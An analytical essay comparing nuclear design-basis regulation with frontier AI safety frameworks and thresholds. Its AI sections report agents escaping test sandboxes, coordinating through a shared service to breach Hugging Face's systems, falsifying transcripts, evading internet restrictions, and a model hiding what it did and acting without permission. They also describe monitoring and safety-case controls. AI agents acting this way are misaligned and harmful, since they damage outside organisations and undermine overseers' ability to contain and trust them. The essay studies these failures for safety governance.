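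The majority consisted of the chairman, Kristine Svinicki, and commissioners David Wright and Annie Caputo. The NRC's backfit rule, which governs changes to existing plants, generally allows a new requirement only if it is necessary for adequate protection of the public or if its benefits justify its cost. The majority considered that the 2012 orders already provided adequate protection. Because re-evaluated hazards differed widely between sites, the majority preferred to address them plant by plant. World Nuclear News' *NRC issues final rule on Fukushima lessons* (2019) likewise reports that the hazard analyses would continue outside the rule.

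Jeff Baran, who dissented with Stephen Burns, explained his reasons in a letter to two senators, published by the NRC (2019). He called the vote "a complete U-turn". He wrote that the Commission had repeatedly and unanimously found that protection against the updated hazards was necessary, and that nobody who commented on the proposed rule had questioned this. He argued that case-by-case changes were never meant to replace a general requirement, and noted that the majority had also dropped requirements for drills, staffing and communications. He added that most of the earlier flood estimates were decades old and that climate change was making them worse.

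Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation*, a critical commentary, notes that the task force had wanted owners to update the design basis itself where necessary. The re-evaluations showed that about two-thirds of American plants faced flood hazards beyond their design. That figure may sound worse than it is, because some of the excesses came from heavy local rain that would raise water at a door by a few centimetres, while others came from the failure of an upstream dam. The majority reasonably argued that these call for different remedies.

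On the main question, the dissent has the better argument. If a plant's installed generators flood once in 1,000 years on average, and its portable generators stand on ground just as low, any flood that makes the portable ones necessary also destroys them.

| Where the portable equipment is stored | Chance that crews get it working | All power lost to flooding |
|---|---|---|
| Same level as the installed generators | Any | 1 in 1,000 a year |
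| Above the 10,000-year flood | 50% | 1 in 1,800 |
| Above the 10,000-year flood | 90% | 1 in 5,300 |

The draft and the final rule may differ less in practice than their wording suggests. By 2019 many owners had already checked, at the NRC's request, whether their strategies would work in the re-evaluated floods and earthquakes. But voluntary measures can lapse, as the severe-accident guidelines and the frost protection at Texas power stations did.

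### Europe and the international standard

The usual calculation checks that a plant survives its design earthquake or flood. In the European stress tests, which began in 2011, operators instead raised the assumed hazard step by step and reported the level at which the plant would lose an essential function. They also had to assume losses of power and cooling, however unlikely. Teams from other countries then reviewed the results from 17 countries, including Switzerland and Ukraine.

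In October 2012 the European Commission reported that 62 of 145 reactors did not meet current standards for calculating flood risk, and 54 did not meet those for earthquakes. It wanted estimates based on events with a return period of 10,000 years. At 81 reactors, the equipment for severe accidents was not stored where it would survive widespread destruction and be quick to reach. The Commission estimated that improvements would cost 10 to 25 billion euros. The tests looked for cliff edges but did not define how far away a cliff edge had to be, which national regulators decided for themselves.

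In 2012 France's nuclear regulator ordered EDF, which runs all the country's power reactors, to create a "hardened core" at each plant. This limited set of equipment must keep working in events well beyond the design basis, so that it can prevent a severe accident or limit its radioactive releases, and let staff manage the emergency. It must withstand an earthquake 50% stronger than the one used to design the rest of the plant, and at least as strong as the motion expected once in 20,000 years. Protecting a few items to this level costs far less than rebuilding a whole plant.

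Every reactor received an additional diesel generator, although the deadline slipped from the end of 2018 to 2020. EDF also set up a rapid response force of about 300 people at four bases, able to help any of its plants within 24 hours. The remaining work on the hardened core is spread over the reactors' ten-yearly safety reviews, so at some reactors it will not be finished until well into the 2030s.

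The IAEA made a similar change in its 2012 design standard, which introduced "design extension conditions", accidents worse than design basis accidents that designers must still consider. One group covers multiple failures without serious fuel damage, such as a station blackout, and the other covers core melting. Analysts may use realistic assumptions for these accidents instead of the deliberately pessimistic ones used for design basis accidents. A 2016 revision added a requirement that equipment needed to prevent a large radioactive release have a margin above the design level for natural hazards.

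Strictly, a design extension condition is part of the design, so the IAEA has moved some of what used to lie beyond the design basis into the design.

### Japan's two levels

Before 2011, measures against severe accidents were voluntary in Japan. Rules that took effect in July 2013 made them compulsory for both old and new plants. Owners had to raise their design earthquakes and tsunamis where necessary, keep water out of important rooms and install several sources of power. Power trucks and pump trucks must stand well away from the reactor buildings and from each other, and a site must be able to manage for seven days without outside help. Existing reactors could not restart until they met the new hazard estimates, unlike in the United States.

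| Approach | Starting point | What the extra equipment must survive |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2019 | Loss of all AC power and normal cooling water | Events of the original design size |
| IAEA, 2012 and 2016 | Multiple failures, core melt | Natural hazards above the design level, by a margin |
| European stress tests | Hazard raised until the plant fails | No common level |
| France, 2012 | Extreme event affecting a whole site | An earthquake 50% above the design |
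| Japan, 2013 | Severe accident, loss of a large area | The new, higher design values |

The Japanese rules also require a second, protected control room with its own power and pumps, in case terrorists attack the plant with an aircraft. Such a facility would also help after many natural disasters. The regulator first set a single deadline for all plants, then allowed five years from the approval of each plant's construction plans. When Kyushu Electric missed that deadline at Sendai in 2020, Unit 1 had to shut down for several months. *Japan verlängert die Fristen für Anti-Terror-Anlagen in Atomkraftwerken* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the regulator extended the deadlines again in August 2026, which averted another shutdown.

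The Japan Society of Civil Engineers, whose 2002 method had underestimated the tsunami at Fukushima, proposed its own second level in 2013. It distinguishes "safety", which a plant must maintain up to its design earthquake and tsunami, from "anti-catastrophe" performance, which the plant needs when either is exceeded. Japan's mechanical engineers added that designers should explain the risk of exceedance to the public in advance and get it accepted. The civil engineers acknowledged that their idea was still conceptual. Unlike the French scheme, it doesn't define an earthquake, so an inspector would have nothing definite to check.

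Coastal engineers had been thinking about events beyond the design basis for decades. A 1959 paper on the Sanriku coast recommended open space behind the dikes and evacuation in case the water came over. But most of the money went to walls. Synolakis and Kânoğlu recount that on Okushiri the 1993 tsunami reached 11 m in places and topped a 4.5 m wall built after the previous disaster. Japan replaced it with an 11 m wall, as part of works costing over 600 million dollars.

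The world's deepest breakwater, at Kamaishi in Sanriku, took three decades and nearly 1.5 billion dollars to build, and it largely crumpled in the 2011 tsunami. Even so, a simulation by Japan's port research institute suggested that it had lowered the wave at the town by about 40% and delayed the flooding by six minutes. Since then, the transport ministry has asked designers for breakwaters and sea walls that do not collapse easily when a tsunami exceeds their design height.

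### TEPCO's first restart

On 21 January 2026 TEPCO restarted Unit 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, its first reactor to run since the Fukushima accident and the 15th in Japan to resume operation. The Japan News' *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Reactor Restarts after Delay* (2026) lists a sea wall 15 m above sea level, devices to prevent hydrogen explosions and several backup power sources at the plant.

The Nuclear Regulation Authority had approved the design of Units 6 and 7 under the 2013 rules in December 2017, after more than four years of review. During that review TEPCO disclosed that the plant's earthquake-resistant emergency building, which was meant for events beyond the design basis, might not survive some of the shaking within the new design basis. A building of the same type had proved very useful at Fukushima Daiichi. TEPCO's own analysis had pointed to the weakness since 2014, but the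 company had kept this to itself. It moved the emergency centre into the Unit 5 building.

The regulator also judged TEPCO as an organisation, which the rules did not require for other owners. It obtained written commitments on safety and on cleaning up Fukushima Daiichi and made them legally binding. In April 2021 it barred the company from moving fuel at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa because of security failures, including a worker's use of a colleague's identity card to enter the control room. It lifted the ban in December 2023.

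The restart ran into ordinary faults. An alarm during control rod withdrawal stopped the reactor within a day or so, and a damaged earthing part set off another alarm in March. Commercial operation began on 16 April, nearly two months late (The Straits Times, *Commercial operation begins at TEPCO’s recently rebooted nuclear plant in Japan*). In November TEPCO postponed the restart of a second reactor because of a construction problem (Paraskova, 2026, *Japan’s Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart*). None of these faults tested the emergency equipment, so they are evidence of how careful the company is but don't show how the plant would fare in a large tsunami.

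### Evidence and objections

No American plant appears to have needed its portable equipment in a complete blackout. The longest recent test of emergency power was at Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine, which the war cut off from all outside power for a month from 23 September 2025. Installed diesel generators kept the fuel cool, and the plant obtained enough diesel to run them. But its six reactors had not generated electricity since 2022 and gave off little heat, so operators had far longer to correct any mistake than they would have after a sudden shutdown.

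Inspections have had mixed results. After Fukushima, American owners searched their plants for gaps in flood protection. At St. Lucie in Florida, the owner missed several electrical conduits that lacked seals, and in January 2014 rain that was heavy but far from catastrophic sent about 190 cubic metres of water through them into a building next to the reactor. Checking that a pump is in its shed is much easier than finding a missing seal inside a pipe.

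Critics of the American scheme object first that it depends on people hauling hoses and cables across a wrecked site at night. Defenders reply that crews train for this and that portable equipment is more adaptable than fixed equipment, because nobody has to guess beforehand which room will flood. Both points are right, but the reply would be stronger if the 2019 rule had kept the requirement for drills.

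Another objection is that owners bought ordinary commercial equipment instead of machines qualified to nuclear standards. In early industry data, portable generators and pumps appeared to fail more often than installed ones. The spare set partly compensates for this, but less so if it shares a shed and a maintenance contract with the others. Owners have also asked to count the portable equipment in the risk calculations that let them take installed generators out of service for longer, which would give up part of the added safety margin for convenience.

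The American nuclear industry estimated its spending after Fukushima at about 4 billion dollars, or some 40 million per reactor. Assuming a severe accident costs 100 billion dollars, roughly the 13 trillion yen of the shareholders' suit, the spending pays for itself over 20 years if it lowers each reactor's annual chance of an accident by 2 in 100,000. By 2011 the world had seen three severe accidents at power plants in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one in 5,000. At that rate, the measures need to prevent one accident in ten to pay for themselves. Owners who trust their own, much lower, risk estimates would find the spending harder to justify, but those estimates depend on the same hazard curves whose errors the measures are meant to protect against.

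### The American rewrite of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise all its regulations and to focus reactor safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". The main proposal followed in July 2026. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said it "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism", according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

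NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the proposal itself, would for the first time define "beyond design basis event" in the general definitions for reactors. Draft guidance would set numbers for what counts as too unlikely to design for fully. Analysts would sort events by how often they are expected to start:

- For design basis events, they would keep the traditional pessimistic methods.
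- For rarer events, they could use realistic assumptions and count on all equipment that the event itself had not disabled. They would still have to check for cliff edges.
- Events below the lowest threshold would need no treatment, unless a regulation specifically covers them.

The definitions would bind future applicants, while existing plants could choose to adopt them. The treatment of station blackouts would not change. eCFR's *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events* shows that the 2019 rule was still in force in July 2026. Because that rule covers its events by regulation, the new threshold should not remove them. In August the NRC expected to publish the final version in December 2026.

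The method is weakest for the rarest events. Sorting events by how often they start ignores how severe they would be, so a rare event that disables everything can be excluded alongside a harmless one. The NRC chose this method because sorting by whole accident sequences would require a full risk assessment, which its older licensing rules do not demand. Frequency estimates are also least reliable for the rarest events. In the imaginary example of a coast with disputed earthquake sizes, an analyst using the median estimate would exclude a 10 m wave, but one using the average would not. For natural hazards, at least, the proposal relies mainly on the NRC's existing methods for earthquakes, hurricanes and tornadoes. Draft NRC guidance would require parts whose failure has worse consequences to withstand rarer events, which is similar to the reasoning behind the French hardened core.

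Under another proposal, from December 2025, several rules that the NRC considers obsolete would expire, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO*. One of them requires designers of new reactors to assess the impact of a large aircraft, which the NRC has always considered beyond the design basis. Japan still requires a protected second control room for that event, though it has given owners more time to comply.

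The NRC, which must judge all this, is also shrinking. In October 2026 it completed its first major reactor rule under the 2025 order, on the reuse of government test data. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reported a planned cut of nearly 200 full-time staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell had told Congress in May that the people leaving were the most experienced. Realistic analysis has fewer built-in margins than pessimistic analysis, so it needs more expert checking.

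## What AI developers design their safeguards to withstand

By 2011, the nuclear industry had about 15,000 reactor-years of operating experience to draw on for its rules. Developers of advanced AI published their first safety frameworks in late 2023. In these frameworks, a company lists the severe harms its models might cause and promises stronger safeguards once a model becomes capable of causing them. The companies wrote the rules themselves, though GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a British research centre, notes that the frameworks have since become a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

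### From a feared outcome to a safeguard

An AI developer's safety framework works roughly like a design basis. The company names an outcome it fears, such as a large cyberattack, and sets a capability threshold by describing what a model would need to be able to do to cause it. Staff test each new model against the threshold, and a model above it needs specified safeguards. The thresholds have no annual exceedance probabilities, so the frameworks resemble the bounding scenarios of reactor design more than a hazard curve.

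OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in areas that include biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

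Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built its policy on what its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls if-then commitments, and has refined its capability thresholds as models improved. In 2025, according to its list of changes, it split its threshold for AI research in two, separating the ability to automate entry-level research from the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and sets an alert below each as a safety margin.

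Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold can depend on judgement. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards could give well-resourced attackers significant help, but judged that it had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

A company can also rewrite its framework much faster than it could rebuild a sea wall. Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now includes a table of the safeguards that Anthropic thinks the whole industry would need to keep catastrophic risks low.

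### One threshold, from test to decision

OpenAI applied its highest cybersecurity threshold, Critical, for the first time in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" (working attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers) "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". A model is also Critical if, told only the broad goal, it can work out a new way to attack well-defended systems and carry out the whole attack itself.

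The words "many" and "hardened" are open to interpretation in a way that a water level of 6.1 m is not. In early August, OpenAI tested Astra, an unreleased model. On 6 August its staff concluded from the results and expert assessments that they "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities, and the company announced this the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use in which Astra acted with tools.

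On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations and restricted the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Reaching Critical, the highest threshold, delayed and limited the release but did not prevent it.

Acting because one "cannot rule out" a danger puts the burden of proof on those who say it is absent. TEPCO heard the same reasoning from one specialist in 2008 and waited for a clearer rule. OpenAI acted in a day, which was the better response. But "cannot rule out" also means that OpenAI's tests could no longer show that the model was below the threshold.

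### A short record and limited instruments

The record behind these thresholds is mostly of what AI agents have done. An agent is a model that works towards a goal using tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Anthropic recalls that models were essentially chat interfaces when it wrote its first policy in September 2023. The record of capable agents is therefore at most about three years long, and most of it concerns models that newer ones have replaced.

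The systems change quickly within that record. OpenAI tests cyber skills partly with exercises in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and had its first Critical model seven months later.

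METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the horizon for an 80% success rate doubled about every four months. At that pace, the newest models handle tasks about eight times as long as models did a year earlier, so last year's incidents are weak evidence of what this year's agents can do.

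METR also says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The best models have reached that limit, and METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes kinds of tasks that agents can now complete and that would take people weeks. Like the river gauge at Altenahr, METR's tasks will give only a lower bound for the most extreme cases until METR builds longer ones.

Few incidents are known, and their number is hard to interpret. METR documented dozens across all the major AI companies in a report this year, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's June report plots them by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its permitted scope and how much it concealed. But nobody has published how many agent runs produced these cases, so no one can calculate a rate as one can for earthquakes at nuclear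 sites.

Even a clean record would not justify much confidence. If a developer runs a new model 10,000 times without a serious breach, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the rate of serious breaches per run. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in one set of experiments. At that upper bound, 30,000 runs could still produce about nine serious breaches. The rule also assumes that runs are independent, but the July runs were not.

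Tests before release can miss whole kinds of failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks. During limited internal use, staff saw failures that no existing test had captured. They paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. This went beyond what OpenAI had designed the test setup to contain.

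According to OpenAI's August technical report, staff switched off some of the safeguards that protect the public versions of the models to measure what the models could do at full strength. They relied on isolation instead. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off virtual computer, and was supposed to have no open internet access and no contact with agents on other tasks. The controls were meant to prevent unauthorised network traffic and make agents' network activity visible.

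The list of hazards included unauthorised network access, but the agents were better at obtaining it than the designers had assumed. The report does not list cooperation between agents working on separate tests among the risks for these controls. The breach was therefore larger than the design basis and partly of a kind it did not cover. The sandboxes also shared one internal service that supplied software, and the agents used it to exchange messages and to reach the internet. This made the breach a common-cause failure, like the loss of several generators in one flooded basement.

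METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they gained control of parts of the company's production systems and obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

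The incident began with tasks that may have been unsolvable. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. OpenAI names the agents' search for solutions online as a main cause of the incident, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. In their written reasoning, the agents assumed that the scorer would check how they had found each answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

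Staff saw signs of trouble for weeks beforehand, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who later handled the July incident did not grasp the significance |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to the cyber test | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
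| 4–5 July | The shared service failed, and agents had taken control of it | Staff rebuilt it and tightened access |
| 7 July | | Cyber tests resumed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert, then evidence linking OpenAI's agents to the breach | OpenAI stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |

At TEPCO, too, some people had the crucial evidence, but those who could act on it either did not have it or did not see what it meant. TEPCO had almost three years after its 2008 calculation, whereas OpenAI had about six weeks.

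OpenAI also did not run its automated monitors, which read a model's written reasoning and flag dangerous plans, on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It also found that the settings of its public products cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Both results deserve some caution because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident. The same caution applies to the Jogan estimates that geologists revised after 2011.

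The breach also shows a weakness in the threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, was rated High, not Critical. Yet according to OpenAI's report, the agents worked together without human direction and successfully attacked hardened production systems. This comes close to the second half of the Critical definition. METR found that together the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, so a test that examines one agent at a time would not measure what they can do as a group.

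METR's inquiry had limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at the week from 7 July, so they did not examine the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's response. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls often unreliable. Agents in the test had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but used free computing credits worth about $400,000.

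### What OpenAI changed, and the next failures

OpenAI shut down the internal model that had carried out most of the attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation for the test computers and compulsory monitoring whenever models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in testing or reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts at tasks). Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

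OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company is rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Staff had misconfigured the tests. Like the canal walls in New Orleans, these safeguards failed without being pushed past their design limits, and the remedy is to build the test environment to its specification. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters. It halted its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

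OpenAI's new controls soon failed too. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got through a gap in the internet restrictions and asked a public chatbot a question. The harm was trivial, but the incident came after two months of work on keeping agents off the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Days later it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model. In a *Wall Street Journal* interview quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission.

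By November, OpenAI had decided to train its frontier models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now regularly has its strongest models try to break out of the training system so that staff can find the gaps first.

### Safety cases for training runs

A threshold determines when a company needs safeguards, but someone still has to show that the safeguards are good enough. Operators in the nuclear and aviation industries do this with a safety case. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) define a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting, and propose that AI developers write safety cases too.

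On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use inside or outside the company.

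The documentation must cover how training discourages harmful behaviour, how the sandboxes contain the model and how monitors would catch what gets through. The journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure:

1. The team responsible for the run writes the case.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissent report that looks for holes in it and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The team has to reply.
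3. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
4. Training stops automatically if nobody responds in time to a priority alert. If staff discover a flaw that undermines the case, they must be ready to pause every run that depends on it.

OpenAI keeps its agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can alter. At Hamaoka, the regulator saw only the simulations that the company chose to show, so complete records and a required dissenter would be improvements there. But the people who write OpenAI's safety cases, the dissenter and the people with a veto all work for OpenAI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique based on established safety engineering, identifies limitations in how AI researchers have built safety cases so far and reworks one about models that deceive their developers.

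Outside checks have begun on a small scale. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR, to complement its safety cases. Another of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months to examine, among other things, whether OpenAI's training rewarded models for working against their developers and whether monitors would detect it. OpenAI may ask the assessors to remove confidential information from their reports, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman promised in September.

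OpenAI has since proposed that developers agree on common thresholds and show at each one that their safeguards are adequate before going further, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from 1 December. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not yet specify the threshold or how a developer would pass.

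## Whether design-basis reasoning carries over to AI

Most comparisons between AI and nuclear technology concern weapons, arms races and treaties. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field, and finds that those about domestic safety rules, such as rules for power plants, are fairly recent. The review lists the usual objections to the comparison: AI is software that people can copy and hide, it has many uses, private companies lead its development, it changes very fast, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) accepts some of these objections for weapons but still calls nuclear energy the closest parallel to advanced AI among the industries it examines.

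Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful without close similarity. It can supply concepts, warn against policies that failed and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Learning that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful. This is a fair defence of studying the history, but almost any finding would count as useful by this standard, so it doesn't help a developer decide which safeguards to copy. That decision depends on what each part of the design-basis method needs in order to work.

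### Estimating rates when the hazard keeps changing

A return period is meaningful only if people can count the events and the process that produces them stays roughly the same during the count. Climate change makes the second condition harder to meet for rivers over decades, but new AI models can violate it within months.

Suppose that a certain kind of breach has never happened, but that its rate doubles every four months, as the AI Security Institute estimates the length of task AI agents can complete does. The rate was half of today's four months ago and a quarter eight months ago, so the entire past provides only as much evidence as about 5.8 months at today's rate. By the reasoning behind the 3/*n* bound, twenty years without a breach would be compatible with six breaches a year now. On a river with a constant rate, twenty years without an event would limit the rate to about one event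 in seven years. Breaches may not grow as fast as task length, and better safeguards can reduce them, but if the rate does keep doubling, a longer record without breaches barely lowers the bound on the current rate.

Probabilistic risk assessment, the method of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, needs fewer records of whole accidents because analysts split each accident into steps, estimate a probability for each step and combine the estimates. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues propose using it for AI in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). They acknowledge that an AI model can't be separated into parts with known failure rates, like a reactor's pumps and valves, and compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic during operation. They therefore ask assessors to place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and to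 record the assumptions behind each estimate.

Errors from such bands accumulate. If an attack has five steps and each step's probability is known only to within a factor of ten, the 90% range for the probability of the whole attack spans a factor of about 130, even if the errors are independent and spread evenly across each band on a logarithmic scale.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts and compares two newer proposals. In one, analysts start from historical data on a type of attack, and experts estimate how much AI would raise the number of attempts, the chance of success at each step and the damage. In the other, analysts estimate whether a system passes a risk threshold using a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects whose probabilities they update as evidence arrives.

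Jackson and colleagues point out that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, with little justification. If each of the five steps succeeds 30% of the time and the steps are independent, the attack succeeds 0.24% of the time. But if an AI model skilled enough for one step is skilled enough for all of them, the attack succeeds 30% of the time. The first proposal also tests language models in place of some human experts. Thirty answers from one model may amount to a single opinion, whereas the Japanese civil engineers polled 34 different people about tsunamis.

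People may also trust such estimates too much, but TEPCO made the opposite mistake when it set aside its 2006 hazard curve because the experts' estimates were so far apart. A wide range of estimates can still support a decision when some of them imply an unacceptable risk.

Someone also has to define what is unacceptable. According to Jackson and colleagues, California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over 1 billion dollars in damage. This definition sets the size of the event but gives no probability threshold for "plausibly".

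### Choosing scenarios without frequencies

Nuclear engineers also began without accident frequencies. In the 1950s and 1960s, American regulators judged reactors against a "maximum credible accident", typically a break in the largest cooling pipe, without needing to know how often it would happen.

AI developers choose scenarios in a similar way. Meta's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to how someone could use a model to cause them. For an outcome to be included, staff must, among other conditions, be able to identify a causal path to it and simulate at least one scenario along that path. The outcome must also be impossible with existing tools.

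The largest pipe in a plant sets a physical limit on how bad a pipe break can be, but AI developers know of no such limit. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concedes that developers can set thresholds for current and near-future models, but can hardly anticipate which safeguards will suit much more capable ones. Requiring scenarios that staff can simulate also tends to exclude those nobody has thought of yet, much as the 2002 tsunami method excluded earthquakes in places with no record of one.

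Even with a physical limit, the nuclear scenarios had two weaknesses. First, a scenario that covered small reactors did not necessarily cover large ones. As reactors grew in the 1960s, the regulator's advisers realised that melted fuel from a large one could break through the containment building, which they had relied on as the last barrier. Second, designers and trainers had concentrated on large pipe breaks, but the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island began with a minor fault and a valve that stuck open. The Reactor Safety Study, despite its uncertainty, had already found that small leaks contributed more to the risk than large breaks. This suggests that AI developers should make rough estimates of risk alongside their worst-case scenarios, if only to check that they are preparing for the right kind of event.

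Heidy Khlaaf is a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute who has worked on nuclear systems. In a 2023 paper for the security company Trail of Bits, she argued that a hazard analysis must begin with a defined use and operating environment, as it does for a reactor or an aircraft. Developers instead test a model's general capabilities, and those tests cannot show how much harm it would do in any particular setting. Jackson and colleagues agree that a capability is a source of risk and not a risk in itself.

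Her demand is hard to meet for a chatbot that millions of people use for different purposes, and an attacker would ignore any limits on intended use. But the demand suits many of the settings where models have caused trouble. In OpenAI's cyber tests in July 2026, the computers, tasks and network were all known, so staff could have analysed that setting for hazards as engineers analyse a pump room.

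In *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) criticise governments for weakening nuclear regulation to serve AI, and warn against using generative AI to license nuclear plants.

### Evidence beyond the short record

Geologists made up for a short written record of tsunamis by finding sand that earlier ones had left. For AI, several kinds of evidence go beyond the incidents recorded with current models, but no single kind makes up for the short record.

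| Evidence | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents with weaker models | Kinds of failure, and faults in how companies run their tests | Failures that need abilities the weaker models lacked |
| Theory | Physical limits, and failures to look for | How likely each failure is |
| Deliberate stress tests | What a model can do when testers push it | Whatever testers did not try, and behaviour that changes during tests |
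| Other technologies | How companies and regulators treat warnings | What AI itself can do |

Incidents with weaker models, like tsunami sand, give a minimum for how severe an event can be. But the sand at Sendai was useful because the same plate boundary would produce the next earthquake, whereas developers keep replacing their models. Lessons about a model's surroundings, such as a shared software service or an alert that nobody escalated, last longer because the surroundings can stay the same when the model changes.

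The incident records also have gaps. Workshop participants told Jackson and colleagues that developers highlight successes and leave out failures. Database entries often omit which tools were involved and whether a person or an AI system did most of the work. As attackers adopt AI for ordinary tasks, finding out how often attacks succeed without AI will also become harder.

Theory helped seismologists when they compared how far the plates moved each year with how much of that movement earthquakes released. The nearest equivalent for AI is probably computing power, since a given number of chips can run only so many agents at a given speed. This limits the size of a swarm but not the damage each agent can do.

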